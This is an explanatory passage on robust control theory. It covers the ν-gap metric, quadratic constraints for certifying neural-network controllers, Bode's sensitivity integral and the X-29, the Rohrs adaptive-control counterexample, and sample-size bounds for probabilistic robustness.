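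If the upper bound is below 1 at every frequency, the loop is robustly stable, even though μ itself is hard to compute. In practice, an engineer may reject a good controller because the upper bound is too high, or may be unable to reach a conclusion because the upper and lower bounds are too far apart. Software also usually computes μ only on a grid of frequencies, so it can miss a narrow peak that a lightly damped resonance produces between two grid points.

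## When two plants count as close, and loops with nonlinear parts

A designer usually takes the family to be every plant near the nominal model. So far, "near" has meant that the error Δ in the plant's own response is small. But a designer cares about how plants behave once a controller closes the loop, and two plants that respond similarly on their own may then behave very differently.

Åström and Murray give two pairs of plants that show this. Both pairs contain G₁ = 100/(s + 1), and the other members are

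G₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²),  G₃ = 100/(s − 1).

After a step input, the outputs of G₁ and G₂ both rise to 100 over a few seconds, with G₂ about 0.05 seconds behind. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a worked example for an open-source control toolbox, notes that it would be very hard to tell which of the two had produced a set of noisy measurements. G₃ is unstable, and its output grows as e^t.

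Now close the loop with u = r − y. With G₁, the closed-loop pole is at −101. With G₂, the poles are the roots of

s³ + 81s² + 1680s + 161,600.

Stability requires 81 × 1680 to exceed 161,600, but it is only 136,080. The loop oscillates at about 44 radians per second, with an amplitude that doubles every half second. With G₃, the loop has its pole at −99. It settles at 101% of the requested value and the loop with G₁ at 99%, so the two are almost indistinguishable.

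Where the loop gain is large, S is small and differences between plants have little effect on the closed loop. Stability depends mainly on the frequencies where the gain is near 1. At 100 radians per second, where the gain of G₁ is about 1, the phase of G₃ differs from that of G₁ by one degree, while G₂ lags G₁ by 136 degrees.

The H∞ norm of the difference ranks the pairs in the wrong order. JuliaControl computes 4.84 for G₁ − G₂, which is less than 5% of the steady gain, and infinity for G₁ − G₃. Additive and multiplicative errors cannot turn G₁ into G₃, because Δ has to be stable. The form G/(1 + WΔG) can, with a constant WΔ = −0.02.

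### The ν-gap metric

Vinnicombe's *ν-gap metric* measures distance in a way that suits feedback. For plants with one input and one output, it is

δ(G₁, G₂) = max over ω of |G₁ − G₂| / (√(1 + |G₁|²) · √(1 + |G₂|²)),

provided that 1 + G₁(s)G₁(−s) and 1 + G₂(s)G₁(−s) have the same number of zeros in the right half-plane. If this *winding condition* fails, the distance is 1, the largest possible value. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since the peak may lie at infinite frequency.)

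If we project the complex plane onto a sphere of diameter 1, the fraction is the straight-line distance between the two plants' points on the sphere. All large numbers land near the top, whatever their sign, so G₁ and G₃ are close together at zero frequency, where they equal 100 and −100. For this pair the fraction simplifies to 200/(ω² + 10,001), which peaks at 0.02. For G₁ and G₂, JuliaControl gives 0.89.

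The matching margin of a controller K is

b = min over ω of |1 + GK| / (√(1 + |G|²) · √(1 + |K|²)),

which is the distance on the same sphere between G and −1/K, the value of G that would make the loop oscillate. *If K stabilizes G with margin b, it also stabilizes every plant whose ν-gap from G is less than b.* With K = 1, G₁ has a margin of 0.71. The guarantee therefore covers G₃ and leaves out G₂.

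For any single plant, the guarantee's condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. For example, lowering the gain to 0.2 stabilizes G₂ with a phase margin of 47 degrees, even though the margin b for G₁ is then only 0.21.

MathWorks' documentation for the MATLAB function *gapmetric* gives another close pair, 1/(s − 0.001) and 1/(s + 0.001), whose distance by the formula is 0.002. The page overstates the guarantee when it says that, for values near zero, *any* controller that stabilizes one plant also stabilizes the other. The controller K = 0 leaves the second plant stable and the first unstable. Its margin with the second plant is 0.001, less than the distance between the plants, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The function also computes the older *gap metric*, which compares the sets of input–output pairs that two plants can produce. The gap is never smaller than the ν-gap, so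 a given margin guarantees stability for at least as many plants when the designer uses the ν-gap.

The ν-gap also depends on the units of the signals. Replacing the 100 in G₁ and G₃ with a constant c makes the fraction peak at 2c/(1 + c²). With c = 1 the peak is 1, and unit feedback leaves c/(s − 1) on the boundary of stability. With c = 0.01 the peak is 0.02 again, because both responses are close to zero. But the winding condition fails, so the distance is 1. This is the right result, because a controller with a gain near 1 is far too weak to stabilize 0.01/(s − 1). The metric in effect suits controllers with a gain of around 1. A designer who expects a different gain has to rescale the plant first, which again means choosing weights.

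### Quadratic constraints for nonlinear blocks

All of this assumes a linear loop, but every real actuator has a limit. Under *saturation*, the output w equals the command v up to the limit and stays at the limit for commands beyond it.

The norm bound on Δ is a quadratic inequality, v² − w² ≥ 0. Saturation satisfies it, and also satisfies the stronger inequality

w(v − w) ≥ 0,

since w always lies between 0 and v. Engineers say that saturation lies in the *sector* [0, 1], because its graph lies between lines of slope 0 and 1.

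Take the motor from earlier with k = 2 and the desired speed at zero, so that dy/dt = −2y + 5w and v = −2y. Let V = y². Then

dV/dt = −4y² + 10yw.

Five times the left side of the sector inequality is −10yw − 5w², and adding this to dV/dt gives −4y² − 5w². The added term is never negative, so dV/dt is at most −4y² − 5w², and the speed decays to zero from any starting value. V is a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is positive away from the equilibrium and falls along every trajectory.

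The same argument fails with the norm bound. The designer would add λ(4y² − w²) for some λ ≥ 0, and the result is negative for all y and w only if 4λ(1 − λ) exceeds 25, but it is never more than 1. The norm bound also admits w = −v, an actuator that pushes the wrong way and really does make the motor unstable.

An *integral quadratic constraint* (IQC) generalizes these inequalities. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, pass v and w through a chosen linear filter to get a signal r. The block satisfies the constraint given by a matrix M if

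r(0)ᵀMr(0) + … + r(N)ᵀMr(N) ≥ 0

for every input and every number of time steps N. The sum becomes an integral in continuous time. The filter lets a constraint relate values at different times, and this makes it possible to describe delays, unmodelled dynamics and limits on a curve's slope. The block itself may be nonlinear or vary with time. A saturation whose limit drifts as a battery runs down still satisfies the sector inequality.

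For a plant with several states, the designer sets V = xᵀPx and has a computer search for P and a multiplier for each constraint. The condition that V decreases becomes a *linear matrix inequality*, which standard solvers handle efficiently. If no solution exists, the loop may still be stable, because the constraints usually also allow blocks other than those in the loop.

Saturation often allows only a local guarantee. Suppose dx/dt = x + w, where w is the output of an actuator that follows the command v = −3x up to a limit of 1 in either direction. If x is above 1, even the actuator's full output cannot bring it back. The sector [0, 1] can't certify this loop, since it includes an actuator that does nothing. But if x stays between −r and r for some r above 1/3, the command is at most 3r in size, and the actuator delivers at least 1/(3r) of it. The loop needs more than a third of the command,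 so it is stable for r below 1. Here the *local sector* gives the exact *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the loop returns to equilibrium.

### Tests that use phase

A norm bound discards phase. *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis* (Ponomarev, 2026) starts from a test that uses both gain and phase. The phases of a matrix A are the angles of the complex numbers x*Ax for all nonzero vectors x. A loop of two stable blocks is stable if, at each frequency, either the product of their gains is below 1 or the sum of their phases stays away from 180 degrees. A loop can meet the phase condition at low frequencies, where its gain is high, and the gain condition at high frequencies, where its phase is unknown.

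For the motor with k = 2 and no saturation, L = 10/(s + 2) has a phase between 0 and −90 degrees. If an unknown stable factor multiplies L's gain by any finite amount and shifts its phase by at most 80 degrees, the total lag never reaches 180 degrees, so the loop is stable. No gain test could certify this family, because the factor can be arbitrarily large.

Phase is harder to use in larger networks. Gain bounds multiply along a chain of any length, but the phases of a matrix product can fall outside the sum of the factors' phase ranges. For a product of two blocks, the phases of the eigenvalues still lie within that sum, so the test works for a simple loop, but the argument does not extend to three blocks. Ponomarev's solution uses six quantities for each block, including how far x*Ax stays from zero, and works best when each block is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix.

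A *scaled relative graph* shows a block's gain and phase together. For each input, it plots a point whose distance from the origin is the gain and whose angle is the angle between input and output, along with the point's mirror image. Two blocks form a stable loop if the graph of one stays clear of a suitably inverted graph of the other, provided further conditions ensure that the loop doesn't lose stability as the uncertainty grows from zero. If the uncertain block's graph can lie anywhere in a disc around the origin, the separation test becomes the small-gain test.

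Other regions describe uncertainty with limited phase, or with limits on both gain and phase. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Is Almost All You Need*, study when a test based on such a region is exact, meaning that passing it is necessary as well as sufficient for robustness. For constant matrices with a known reference direction for phase, the test is exact if the region is symmetric about that direction, and generally not otherwise. For dynamic loops, they prove only that passing the test is sufficient for stability.

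### Neural networks in the loop

Each layer of a neural-network controller multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a fixed function, the *activation function*, to each result. If the plant is linear, the activation functions are the only nonlinear part of the loop. Yin and colleagues therefore group them into one block and treat it as Δ, even though they know every weight in the network.

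Tanh lies in the sector [0, 1], but that bound is usually too loose. Yin and colleagues tighten it by first assuming a limit on the inputs to the first layer's activations, then calculating the range that this allows in each later layer. For inputs up to 0.6 in size, tanh lies between lines of slope 0.895 and 1, and for inputs up to 0.1, between lines of slope 0.997 and 1. Each activation contributes one inequality with its own multiplier, and a solver looks for a suitable P. A second set of inequalities keeps the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 inside the region where the assumed limit holds. Every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid then stays there and converges to the equilibrium.

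They certified two controllers that they had trained by reinforcement learning, each with two layers of 32 tanh activations:

- The first balances a pendulum of 0.15 kg and 0.5 metres with limited torque. The certified ellipse lies within 0.73 radians (42 degrees) of upright. Gravity enters through the sine of the angle, so the sine gets its own constraints.
- The second steers a car at 28 metres per second on a straight road. The plant has four states, and the guarantee covers limited steering and any stable actuator error with a norm of up to 0.1.

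For the car, adding constraints on the slope of tanh raised det(P⁻¹) from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so the certified region became about 1.9 times as large, with no change to the controller.

*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) extends the disk margin to loops with nonlinear parts by letting the unknown part of the disk be nonlinear, as long as its gain stays within the bound.

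### Larger regions and larger networks

Sectors are still a crude description of functions the designer knows exactly. The alternative is to check the Lyapunov condition directly. A program such as α,β-CROWN divides the state space into boxes, computes a guaranteed bound on the condition in each, and subdivides the boxes where the bound is too weak.

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) combined the two approaches by using quadratic constraints for the unknown part of the plant and α,β-CROWN for everything known. Their plant was a similar pendulum, and the controller was a small recurrent network with eight activations. They certified a limit on the effect of torque disturbances in one experiment and stability with an input error of up to 25% in the other. The table gives the certified areas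 in the plane of angle and angular speed.

| Method | Disturbance limit (rad²/s) | Stability with 25% input error (rad²/s) | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.03 each |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and same V | 8.2 | 6.0 | 9 and 21 |
| V retrained | 10.8 | 7.1 | 36 and 106 |
| V and controller retrained | 12.5 | 8.1 | 32 and 115 |

The largest region for the disturbance limit is 78 times the size of the first, but a factor of 51 comes from analysing the same controller more accurately. In this example, the first region was small mainly because the analysis was conservative, rather than because the controller was weak.

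Direct checking takes much longer as the number of states grows. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, needed about four seconds to verify each of their two-state plants and 21 hours for a cart with a pole, which has four states. For a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane (six states), they could prove only that trajectories never leave a certain set, and this took 58 hours. For a full quadrotor with 12 states, they simulated more than a million trajectories from the claimed region. All of them converged, which is statistical evidence but does not prove that every starting state in the region converges. Longer searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition.

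Another kind of certificate shows *contraction*, meaning that neighbouring trajectories move closer together. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller for a ten-state quadrotor model in under ten minutes and verified a ten-dimensional region of contraction (*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*).

Near the equilibrium, the decrease in V approaches zero, and numerical bounds cannot distinguish it from no decrease. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium and note that their result does not establish convergence to the equilibrium itself. The matrix inequalities of Yin and colleagues do not need this exclusion. The stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification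 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof for that benchmark applies to the approximation, and extending it to the quadrotor would require a bound on the approximation error.

The size of the network matters less if the rest of the loop is simple. The full matrix inequality grows with the number of neurons, and in tests by Wang, Seiler and colleagues (*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, 2026), a laptop ran out of memory solving it for 80 layers of 50 neurons. Their method solves a smaller inequality whose size depends only on the last two layers, and it certified loops with 5,000 layers. They also applied it to a spacecraft-docking example in which a network with two layers of 256 neurons corrects an LQR and thruster gains are uncertain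 by 5%. The certified upper bound on the effect of a thrust disturbance on the spacecraft's state was 1.23, compared with 1.15 for the full inequality and 1.79 for a small-gain test. In all these examples, the loop is linear apart from the network and the uncertain blocks.

### How far this is from working robots

The pendulum and car controllers of 2020 have roughly 1,200 weights each. A quadrotor benchmark in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) still uses two layers of 32 neurons, and its task is to bound the states the quadrotor can reach in a few steps, not to prove stability. The docking network has about 67,000 weights. OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot-arm policy released in 2024, has 7 billion parameters, about 100,000 times as many as the docking network.

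OpenVLA differs in its input as well as its size. It takes camera images, so a stability proof would need a model of how the scene produces each image, with a bound on that model's error. Walking robots often use much smaller networks, but their dynamics are harder to analyze. The direct proofs of convergence by Li and colleagues cover systems with at most four state variables. A four-legged robot with three joints per leg has 36, counting the position and motion of its body, and its equations change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground.

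## What no fixed controller can achieve

When a loop fails a robustness test, the designer can look for a better controller or a less pessimistic test. Sometimes neither helps, because no fixed linear controller has the desired property.

### Two plants with no common controller

Take again the unstable plant whose actuator may be wired either way round, so that G is 1/(s − 1) or −1/(s − 1). Write the controller as K = N/M, where N and M are polynomials in s, the degree of M is at least that of N, and the leading coefficient of M is 1. The closed-loop poles are the roots of

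(s − 1)M + N for the first plant,
(s − 1)M − N for the second.

At s = 1 the terms with M vanish, which leaves N(1) and −N(1), so at least one of the two polynomials is zero or negative there. Both polynomials tend to +∞ as s increases, because (s − 1)M has a higher degree than N. One of them therefore has a real root at 1 or above, and with the corresponding wiring the error grows at least as fast as e^t.

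The condition on the degrees excludes only controllers whose gain rises without limit as frequency rises. One of these, K = 2s + 2, stabilizes both plants in theory, with the closed-loop pole at −1/3 for the first and −3 for the second. But it requires a perfect differentiator. If the controller has a lag of one millisecond, the proof applies again and the second loop has an unstable pole near 1,000.

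*Simultaneous stabilization* is the search for one controller that stabilizes several given plants. The pair violates Kwakernaak's condition that the gain at high frequency keep the same sign, but that alone does not rule out a common controller. For example, the stable plants 1/(s + 1) and −1/(s + 1) also violate it, and a gain of 0.5 stabilizes both. With the unstable pair, a controller that does nothing fails, and any action strong enough to stabilize one plant pushes the other in the wrong direction.

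### Bode's integral

Even for a single, perfectly known plant, feedback cannot reduce errors at all frequencies. Hendrik Bode of Bell Labs found a relation that expresses this limit when L = GK is stable, and in the 1980s Freudenberg and Looze extended it to unstable L. The general form, still known as Bode's integral, is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π(p₁ + p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the real parts of the poles of L in the right half-plane, including any that belong to the controller. It holds if the closed loop is stable and L has at least two more poles than zeros. When L has no unstable poles, the right side is zero, which is Bode's original result.

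The logarithm of the sensitivity function's magnitude is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces errors and positive where it amplifies them. If the loop transfer function L is stable, the negative and positive areas are equal, so reducing errors at some frequencies increases them at others. Unstable poles in L make the net area positive, so the amplification outweighs the reduction.

In the earlier motor loop with k = 2, |S| is below 1 at every frequency. The relation does not apply to this loop because its L, 10/(s + 2), has only one more pole than zeros. Adding a sensor with a lag of 0.05 seconds, 1/(0.05s + 1), adds a second pole, and the relation then applies.

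| Gain k | S at zero frequency | Feedback amplifies errors above | Peak of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 12 rad/s | 1.21 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 32 rad/s | 2.30 |

In *Respect the Unstable*, the published version of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) calls the conserved quantity "dirt". A designer who digs a hole at one frequency has to pile the dirt up at another.

Stein argues that a designer cannot in practice spread the dirt in a thin layer over the infinite range of high frequencies. Doing so would require the Nyquist curve to follow a circle of radius just under 1 around −1 over a wide range of frequencies. The designer would need an accurate model throughout that range, and no physical system has one. Stein therefore defines the *available bandwidth* Ωₐ as the frequency up to which the loop can follow its design closely, and nearly all the dirt has to fit below it.

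### Unstable poles, zeros and delay

A second limit is that T must equal 1 at every unstable pole p of the plant if the closed loop is stable, because GK is infinite there. The magnitude of a stable transfer function in the right half-plane never exceeds its peak on the imaginary axis, so ‖T‖∞ is at least 1 for any unstable plant.

Delay and right-half-plane zeros raise this minimum. With a delay τ and a zero at z, T contains the factor e^(−τs)(z − s)/(z + s), which the controller cannot cancel. The factor has size 1 at every frequency, so dividing T by it leaves the peak unchanged, but it changes the value at p. The result is

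‖T‖∞ ≥ e^(pτ) · (z + p)/|z − p|.

Without a zero, the lower bound on ‖T‖∞ is e^(pτ). *40 years of robust control* (Doyle, 2014) applies this bound to a person balancing a stick with a reaction delay τ of 0.3 seconds. If all the mass is at the top, the pole p is √(g/l) for a stick of length l. The bound is 2.6 for a one-metre stick and 6.5 for a 25-centimetre stick. Since the margin for relative model error is 1/‖T‖∞, anyone balancing the short stick must be vulnerable to some error of about 15%, no matter how skilled they are. Looking halfway up the stick instead of at the top adds a zero at √2·p, which multiplies the bound by 5.8.

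Doyle's 1978 example showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins. According to the slides, no other design method can guarantee a margin for all plants either, because the best possible margin depends on the plant.

### The X-29

The X-29 was an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. The designers wanted slight instability at supersonic speed, where it makes an aircraft more efficient. But the point where lift acts moves forward at subsonic speed, and the unstable pole reached about 6 radians per second. At that rate, deviations double every 0.12 seconds, roughly as fast as those of a one-foot stick balanced on end.

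Stein estimated the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second and asked how low the peak of |S| could be. In the best case, |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, stays at its peak M up to Ωₐ, and equals 1 beyond that. Bode's integral then gives

M = e^((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ).

With p = 6 and Ωₐ = 40, M is 1.60 even if the designer asks for no error reduction at low frequencies (Ω₁ = 0). The X-29 needed Ω₁ = 3, for which the formula gives M = 1.73 (Stein's figure is about 1.75).

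The formula 2 arcsin(1/(2M)) gives the smallest phase margin compatible with a peak of M, as Grauer (2025) points out in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*. Stein treated the formula's results, 36 degrees for M = 1.60 and 34 for M = 1.73, as upper limits and concluded that the aircraft could not meet the military requirement of 45 degrees. This does not follow, because the actual margin can be larger. One of Grauer's X-29 models has a peak of 1.8, which guarantees only 32 degrees, but its phase margin is 45.

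The conclusion nevertheless held in practice. Stein's realizable version of the ideal curve has a phase margin of 35 degrees, as do Grauer's two most unstable models. Several design teams failed to find an acceptable controller, and the X-29 flew only because it received an exemption from the specification. For the peak M alone to guarantee a margin of 45 degrees, it could be no more than 1.31, which would require an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second.

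Grauer also disputes Stein's explanation for the figure of 40 radians per second. Stein attributed it to airframe bending and the computer's sampling rate, and treated it as a property of the hardware that no controller could change. According to Grauer, the first bending modes were at about 70 radians per second and the sampling was fast enough. The main constraint was an actuator pole at 20.2 radians per second, which the controller partly offset by adding phase lead. In one model, the effective bandwidth was 25 radians per second with the basic controller, 16 after adding the sensor and filters, and 40 after adding the lead. Bode's integral had the same value in all three cases, as the theory requires.

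The integral is therefore an exact limit, whereas the estimate of 1.6 depends on Ωₐ, which the controller can change. The estimate was also optimistic, since Grauer's models with a pole at about 5 radians per second have peaks of 2.0 and 2.7, while Stein's formula gives 1.6. Grauer also found the method optimistic for NASA's X-59, and judged it useful for insight but too imprecise to set requirements.

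Large commands make the problem worse because control surfaces have a maximum speed. Stein compares this limit to a loss of available bandwidth. A prototype of the Saab Gripen, about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in 1989, and media reports attributed the crash to how its control laws behaved when the surfaces reached their maximum speed.

### The price of a wide family

The available bandwidth ends where relative model error approaches 100%, so a designer who admits more error at high frequencies also lowers Ωₐ. Rearranging Stein's formula shows what this costs:

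Ω₁ = Ωₐ ln M − πp.

Suppose that the peak M may be at most 2 and the unstable pole is at 6. With a bandwidth Ωₐ of 40 radians per second, errors can be small up to a frequency Ω₁ of about 9. With Ωₐ = 30, Ω₁ falls to 2, and with Ωₐ below about 27, no controller can keep M within the limit. Reducing the bandwidth by a quarter, from 40 to 30, therefore reduces Ω₁ by more than three quarters. For a stable plant, the same change would reduce Ω₁ by only a quarter.

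*Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar trade-off for large networks with linear dynamics. Such networks can tolerate changes in their connection strengths or respond efficiently to outside signals, but cannot do both as well as possible.

### "Robust yet fragile"

A more ambitious claim is that making a system robust to some changes makes it fragile to others. Carlson and Doyle (2000), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, illustrated this with a forest on a square grid. A spark lands at random, more often in some places than in others, and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The designer adds trees one at a time and tries to maximize the average number that survive. Even a little design produces dense forests separated by firebreaks, which lose few trees to the expected sparks but many to unexpected ones.

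A row of 100 sites with one firebreak shows why. If sparks always land in the first ten sites, the best place for the break is site 11, which saves 89 trees. But a spark on the other side of that break leaves only ten. A break at site 50 saves about half the trees wherever the spark lands. If a tree grows in the break, any spark burns the whole row in either design.

Together with Alderson and Doyle's later paper, this work gives an argument with four premises:

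1. Making a system work under ideal conditions takes only a small part of its complexity. Most of the rest keeps it working when its surroundings and components vary.
2. The mechanisms that do this, above all feedback, suit the disturbances that designers expected or that evolution has already met.
3. The same mechanisms can cause extreme failures if they break down, if someone hijacks them, or if a new kind of disturbance arrives.
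4. Designers respond to each new fragility by adding mechanisms, which bring new fragilities.

Highly designed or evolved systems are robust to common disturbances but very fragile to rare ones and to design flaws. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) describes this behaviour as "inevitably intertwined" with their specialized internal structure.

The forest supports the second premise, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is inevitable, since the designer could have chosen the break at site 50 and accepted a lower yield. Bode's integral doesn't establish the general claim either, because it is a theorem about one quantity in linear loops. Even there, designers can often improve a bad design while giving up little, as loop transfer recovery showed for Doyle's LQG example.

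*Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness and evolvability in biology, gives a milder version of the third and fourth premises, in which new components only sometimes introduce new vulnerabilities. A new component can still be a net gain if the conditions it protects against are more frequent and harmful than the ones it exposes the system to. Alderson and Doyle themselves describe preventing the spiral as the ideal, so they leave room for exceptions to the fourth premise. A separate objection is to extending the argument from engineering to biology. In his slides, Doyle applies bounds like the one for stick balancing to organisms, and quotes reviewers who rejected such universal laws. One wrote that establishing universality "is simply wrong", and others objected that biological systems are too diverse.

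Empirical support for the hypothesis is limited. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2008), Nayak, Salim and colleagues varied the parameters of three models of cell division and found that the most sensitive mechanisms included targets of experimental cancer drugs. This fits the hypothesis, but a system can have a few very sensitive parts for reasons other than its robustness. Pasqualetti and colleagues wrote in 2020 that convincing theories of why large networks are fragile were still lacking.

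Optimizing for a stated set of conditions gives no protection outside that set, and may reduce what protection there was. This claim is weaker, but it still holds and matters for any robust design.

### Adaptation and the Rohrs counterexample

An adaptive controller can sometimes cover a family of plants that no fixed controller can. The proof for the two wirings assumes that N and M are fixed, so it does not apply to an adaptive controller, and one that switches between gains of 2 and −2 can handle both plants. Adaptation does not remove the other limits, because once the gains settle, the loop is linear again and Bode's integral applies.

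By 1980, several groups had proved that adaptive controllers would stabilize any plant in very large families. Their proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper bound on the number of the plant's poles and exactly how many more poles than zeros it had. Kwakernaak noted that some of these proofs also required knowing the sign of the high-frequency gain, so those schemes did not cover the two wirings.

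Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when the assumption about the poles is slightly wrong. The controller treats the plant as 2/(s + 1) and tries to make it respond like 3/(s + 3). The true plant has an extra factor,

229/(s² + 30s + 229),

which barely affects slow signals. The control is u = k₁r − k₂y. The controller adjusts both gains continuously, using the error e between the measured output and the desired response:

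dk₁/dt = −e·r,  dk₂/dt = e·y.

In the model, the loop is stable for any positive k₂. With the extra factor, it is stable for a fixed k₂ only up to about 17. The simulations started with k₂ at 0.65, so a controller fixed at that value would have had a gain margin of about 26.

The adaptive loop became unstable in two ways. When the reference contained a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, where the true plant lags by 180 degrees, the corrections reinforced the error. The loop soon became unstable, although the gains were still in the range that is stable when they are held fixed. A sine wave at 8 radians per second did not destabilize the loop as a reference, but as a disturbance at the output it made k₂ drift upward while the output seemed to settle, until the loop became unstable.

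Even a constant disturbance, which could not destabilize a fixed linear loop, can cause this drift. When r = 0, the desired output is zero, so e = y and dk₂/dt = y², which is never negative. If the sensor reads 3 units too high, the measured output settles near 3/(1 + 2k₂), which approaches zero but never reaches it, so k₂ keeps rising and passes 17 after about 800 seconds. If the disturbance is halved, k₂ takes four times as long to reach 17.

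Rohrs concluded in a 1982 thesis that engineers could not confidently use any of the adaptive algorithms he examined. The 1985 paper is slightly milder and allows their use when a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" is available.

Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the paper, blamed the choice of reference signal. A constant reference can determine only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two gains, k₁ and k₂. Any pair with k₁ = k₂ + ½ gives the right steady output, so disturbances can push the gains along this line without causing an error that would correct them. A sufficiently strong, slow sine wave in the reference determines both gains. If the reference is not informative enough, the controller can add a test signal or stop adapting. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that such signals help, but warned that they must be strong enough to outweigh the destabilizing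 effects and that the controller may still tolerate only extremely small model errors.

Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) traced the fragility to the older proofs, which rely on a phase condition that small neglected time constants can violate. They studied stability when the gains adapt slowly. Bar-Kana (1990), in *Rohrs examples and robustness of simple adaptive control*, argued that neglected dynamics are not necessarily the cause, and that simple adaptive controllers stay stable within the same gain limits as fixed ones. This argument fits the slow drift, where instability begins once k₂ passes 17, but not the failure at 16.1 radians per second as Rohrs and colleagues describe it.

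Later designs changed the adaptation rule. Ioannou and Kokotovic proposed adding a leak that pulls the gains back towards zero. With dk₂/dt = y² − 0.1k₂, the gain in the example settles at 2.5 instead of passing 17. The leak also pulls gains away from their correct values when there is no disturbance, and with an unstable plant the gain can fall until the error starts to grow again. Other designs stop adapting whenever the error is small enough for a disturbance to explain it, which requires a bound on the disturbance. Others confine the gains to a fixed range, such as k₂ below 10, in which the designer has already shown that every plant in the family is stable. The fixed range prevents the drift, but to prevent the failure at 16.1 radians per second the designer also has to filter the reference or slow the adaptation.

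## Probability instead of the worst case

A designer who cannot stabilize every plant in a family can put a probability distribution D on the family and limit the *probability of instability*,

P = Pr(K does not stabilize G), for a random plant G with distribution D.

P must be at most some small ε. If the failure is something other than instability, such as a steady error above 20%, P is called the *violation probability*.

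In *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems* (1989), Stengel and Ryan estimated P for Doyle's LQG example. They drew the actuator's gain factor m from a normal distribution centred near 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, calculated the closed-loop poles for each draw, and counted the unstable cases. With f = d = 4, the lower limit of the LQG gains, 48% of the draws were unstable, compared with 96% for f = d = 100 and the same spread in m.

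### What a small risk can buy

Estimating P is much easier than exact worst-case analysis, which is NP-hard with many real parameters. Each draw is a single known plant, and a computer finds its poles almost instantly.

Accepting a small P may also allow a much larger family. Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, consider the characteristic polynomial

(s + 1)¹²(s² + 0.002s + 1),

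whose twelve lowest coefficients can each be off by up to r. By Kharitonov's theorem, every polynomial in the family is stable if r is below 0.021. At r = 0.03, about 40% more, some members are unstable, but in 100,000 uniform draws only 49 were.

Lagoa and Barmish compare the unstable region to icicles that reach into the box of parameter values from its edges. The tip of the longest icicle sets the worst-case limit, even if the icicles fill little of the box. They report that this pattern is common, especially with many parameters. *Modulating Robustness in Control Design* (Garatti and Campi, 2013) describes the same trade-off for performance, where a designer can guarantee a better result by accepting a lower probability that the guarantee holds.

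### How many samples are enough

Suppose the designer draws N plants independently from D, and a fraction p̂ of them fail. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

Pr(p̂ − P ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λNε) · E[e^(λN(p̂ − P))].

N(p̂ − P) is a sum of N independent terms, one per plant, and each multiplies the expected value by at most e^(λ²/8). The right side is therefore at most e^(N(λ²/8 − λε)), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2Nε²). Doubling this covers errors in the other direction. To keep the chance of an error above ε below δ, it is enough that

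N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating P to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence therefore takes 38,005 samples.

Showing that P is small takes far fewer if no sampled plant fails. If P were above ε, the chance of N passes in a row would be less than (1 − ε)^N. Setting this to at most δ gives

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is 688 samples. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) states the same rule for performance. After 688 draws, the designer can be 99.9% confident that at most 1% of plants perform worse than the worst one sampled.

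| ε | Samples to estimate P to within ε | Samples to show P ≤ ε, if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 381 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 38,005 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 3,800,452 | 6,905 |

(All values are for 99.9% confidence.)

Neither formula contains the number of uncertain parameters, because each sampled plant either passes or fails, and the draws behave like tosses of a biased coin however many parameters determine the outcome. The formulas don't contain D either, although the draws must come from it.

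When Stengel and Ryan applied enough loop transfer recovery to Doyle's example, they found no failures in 3,500 draws and estimated P as zero. By the no-failures rule, this shows with 99.9% confidence that P is below 0.2%, but not that it is zero.

Both rules also assume that the designer chose K before drawing the samples. If the designer tests many candidate controllers, a bad one may pass by luck. Alamo and colleagues correct for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates. Since δ appears only inside a logarithm, a million candidates raise the requirement from 688 samples to just 2,062.

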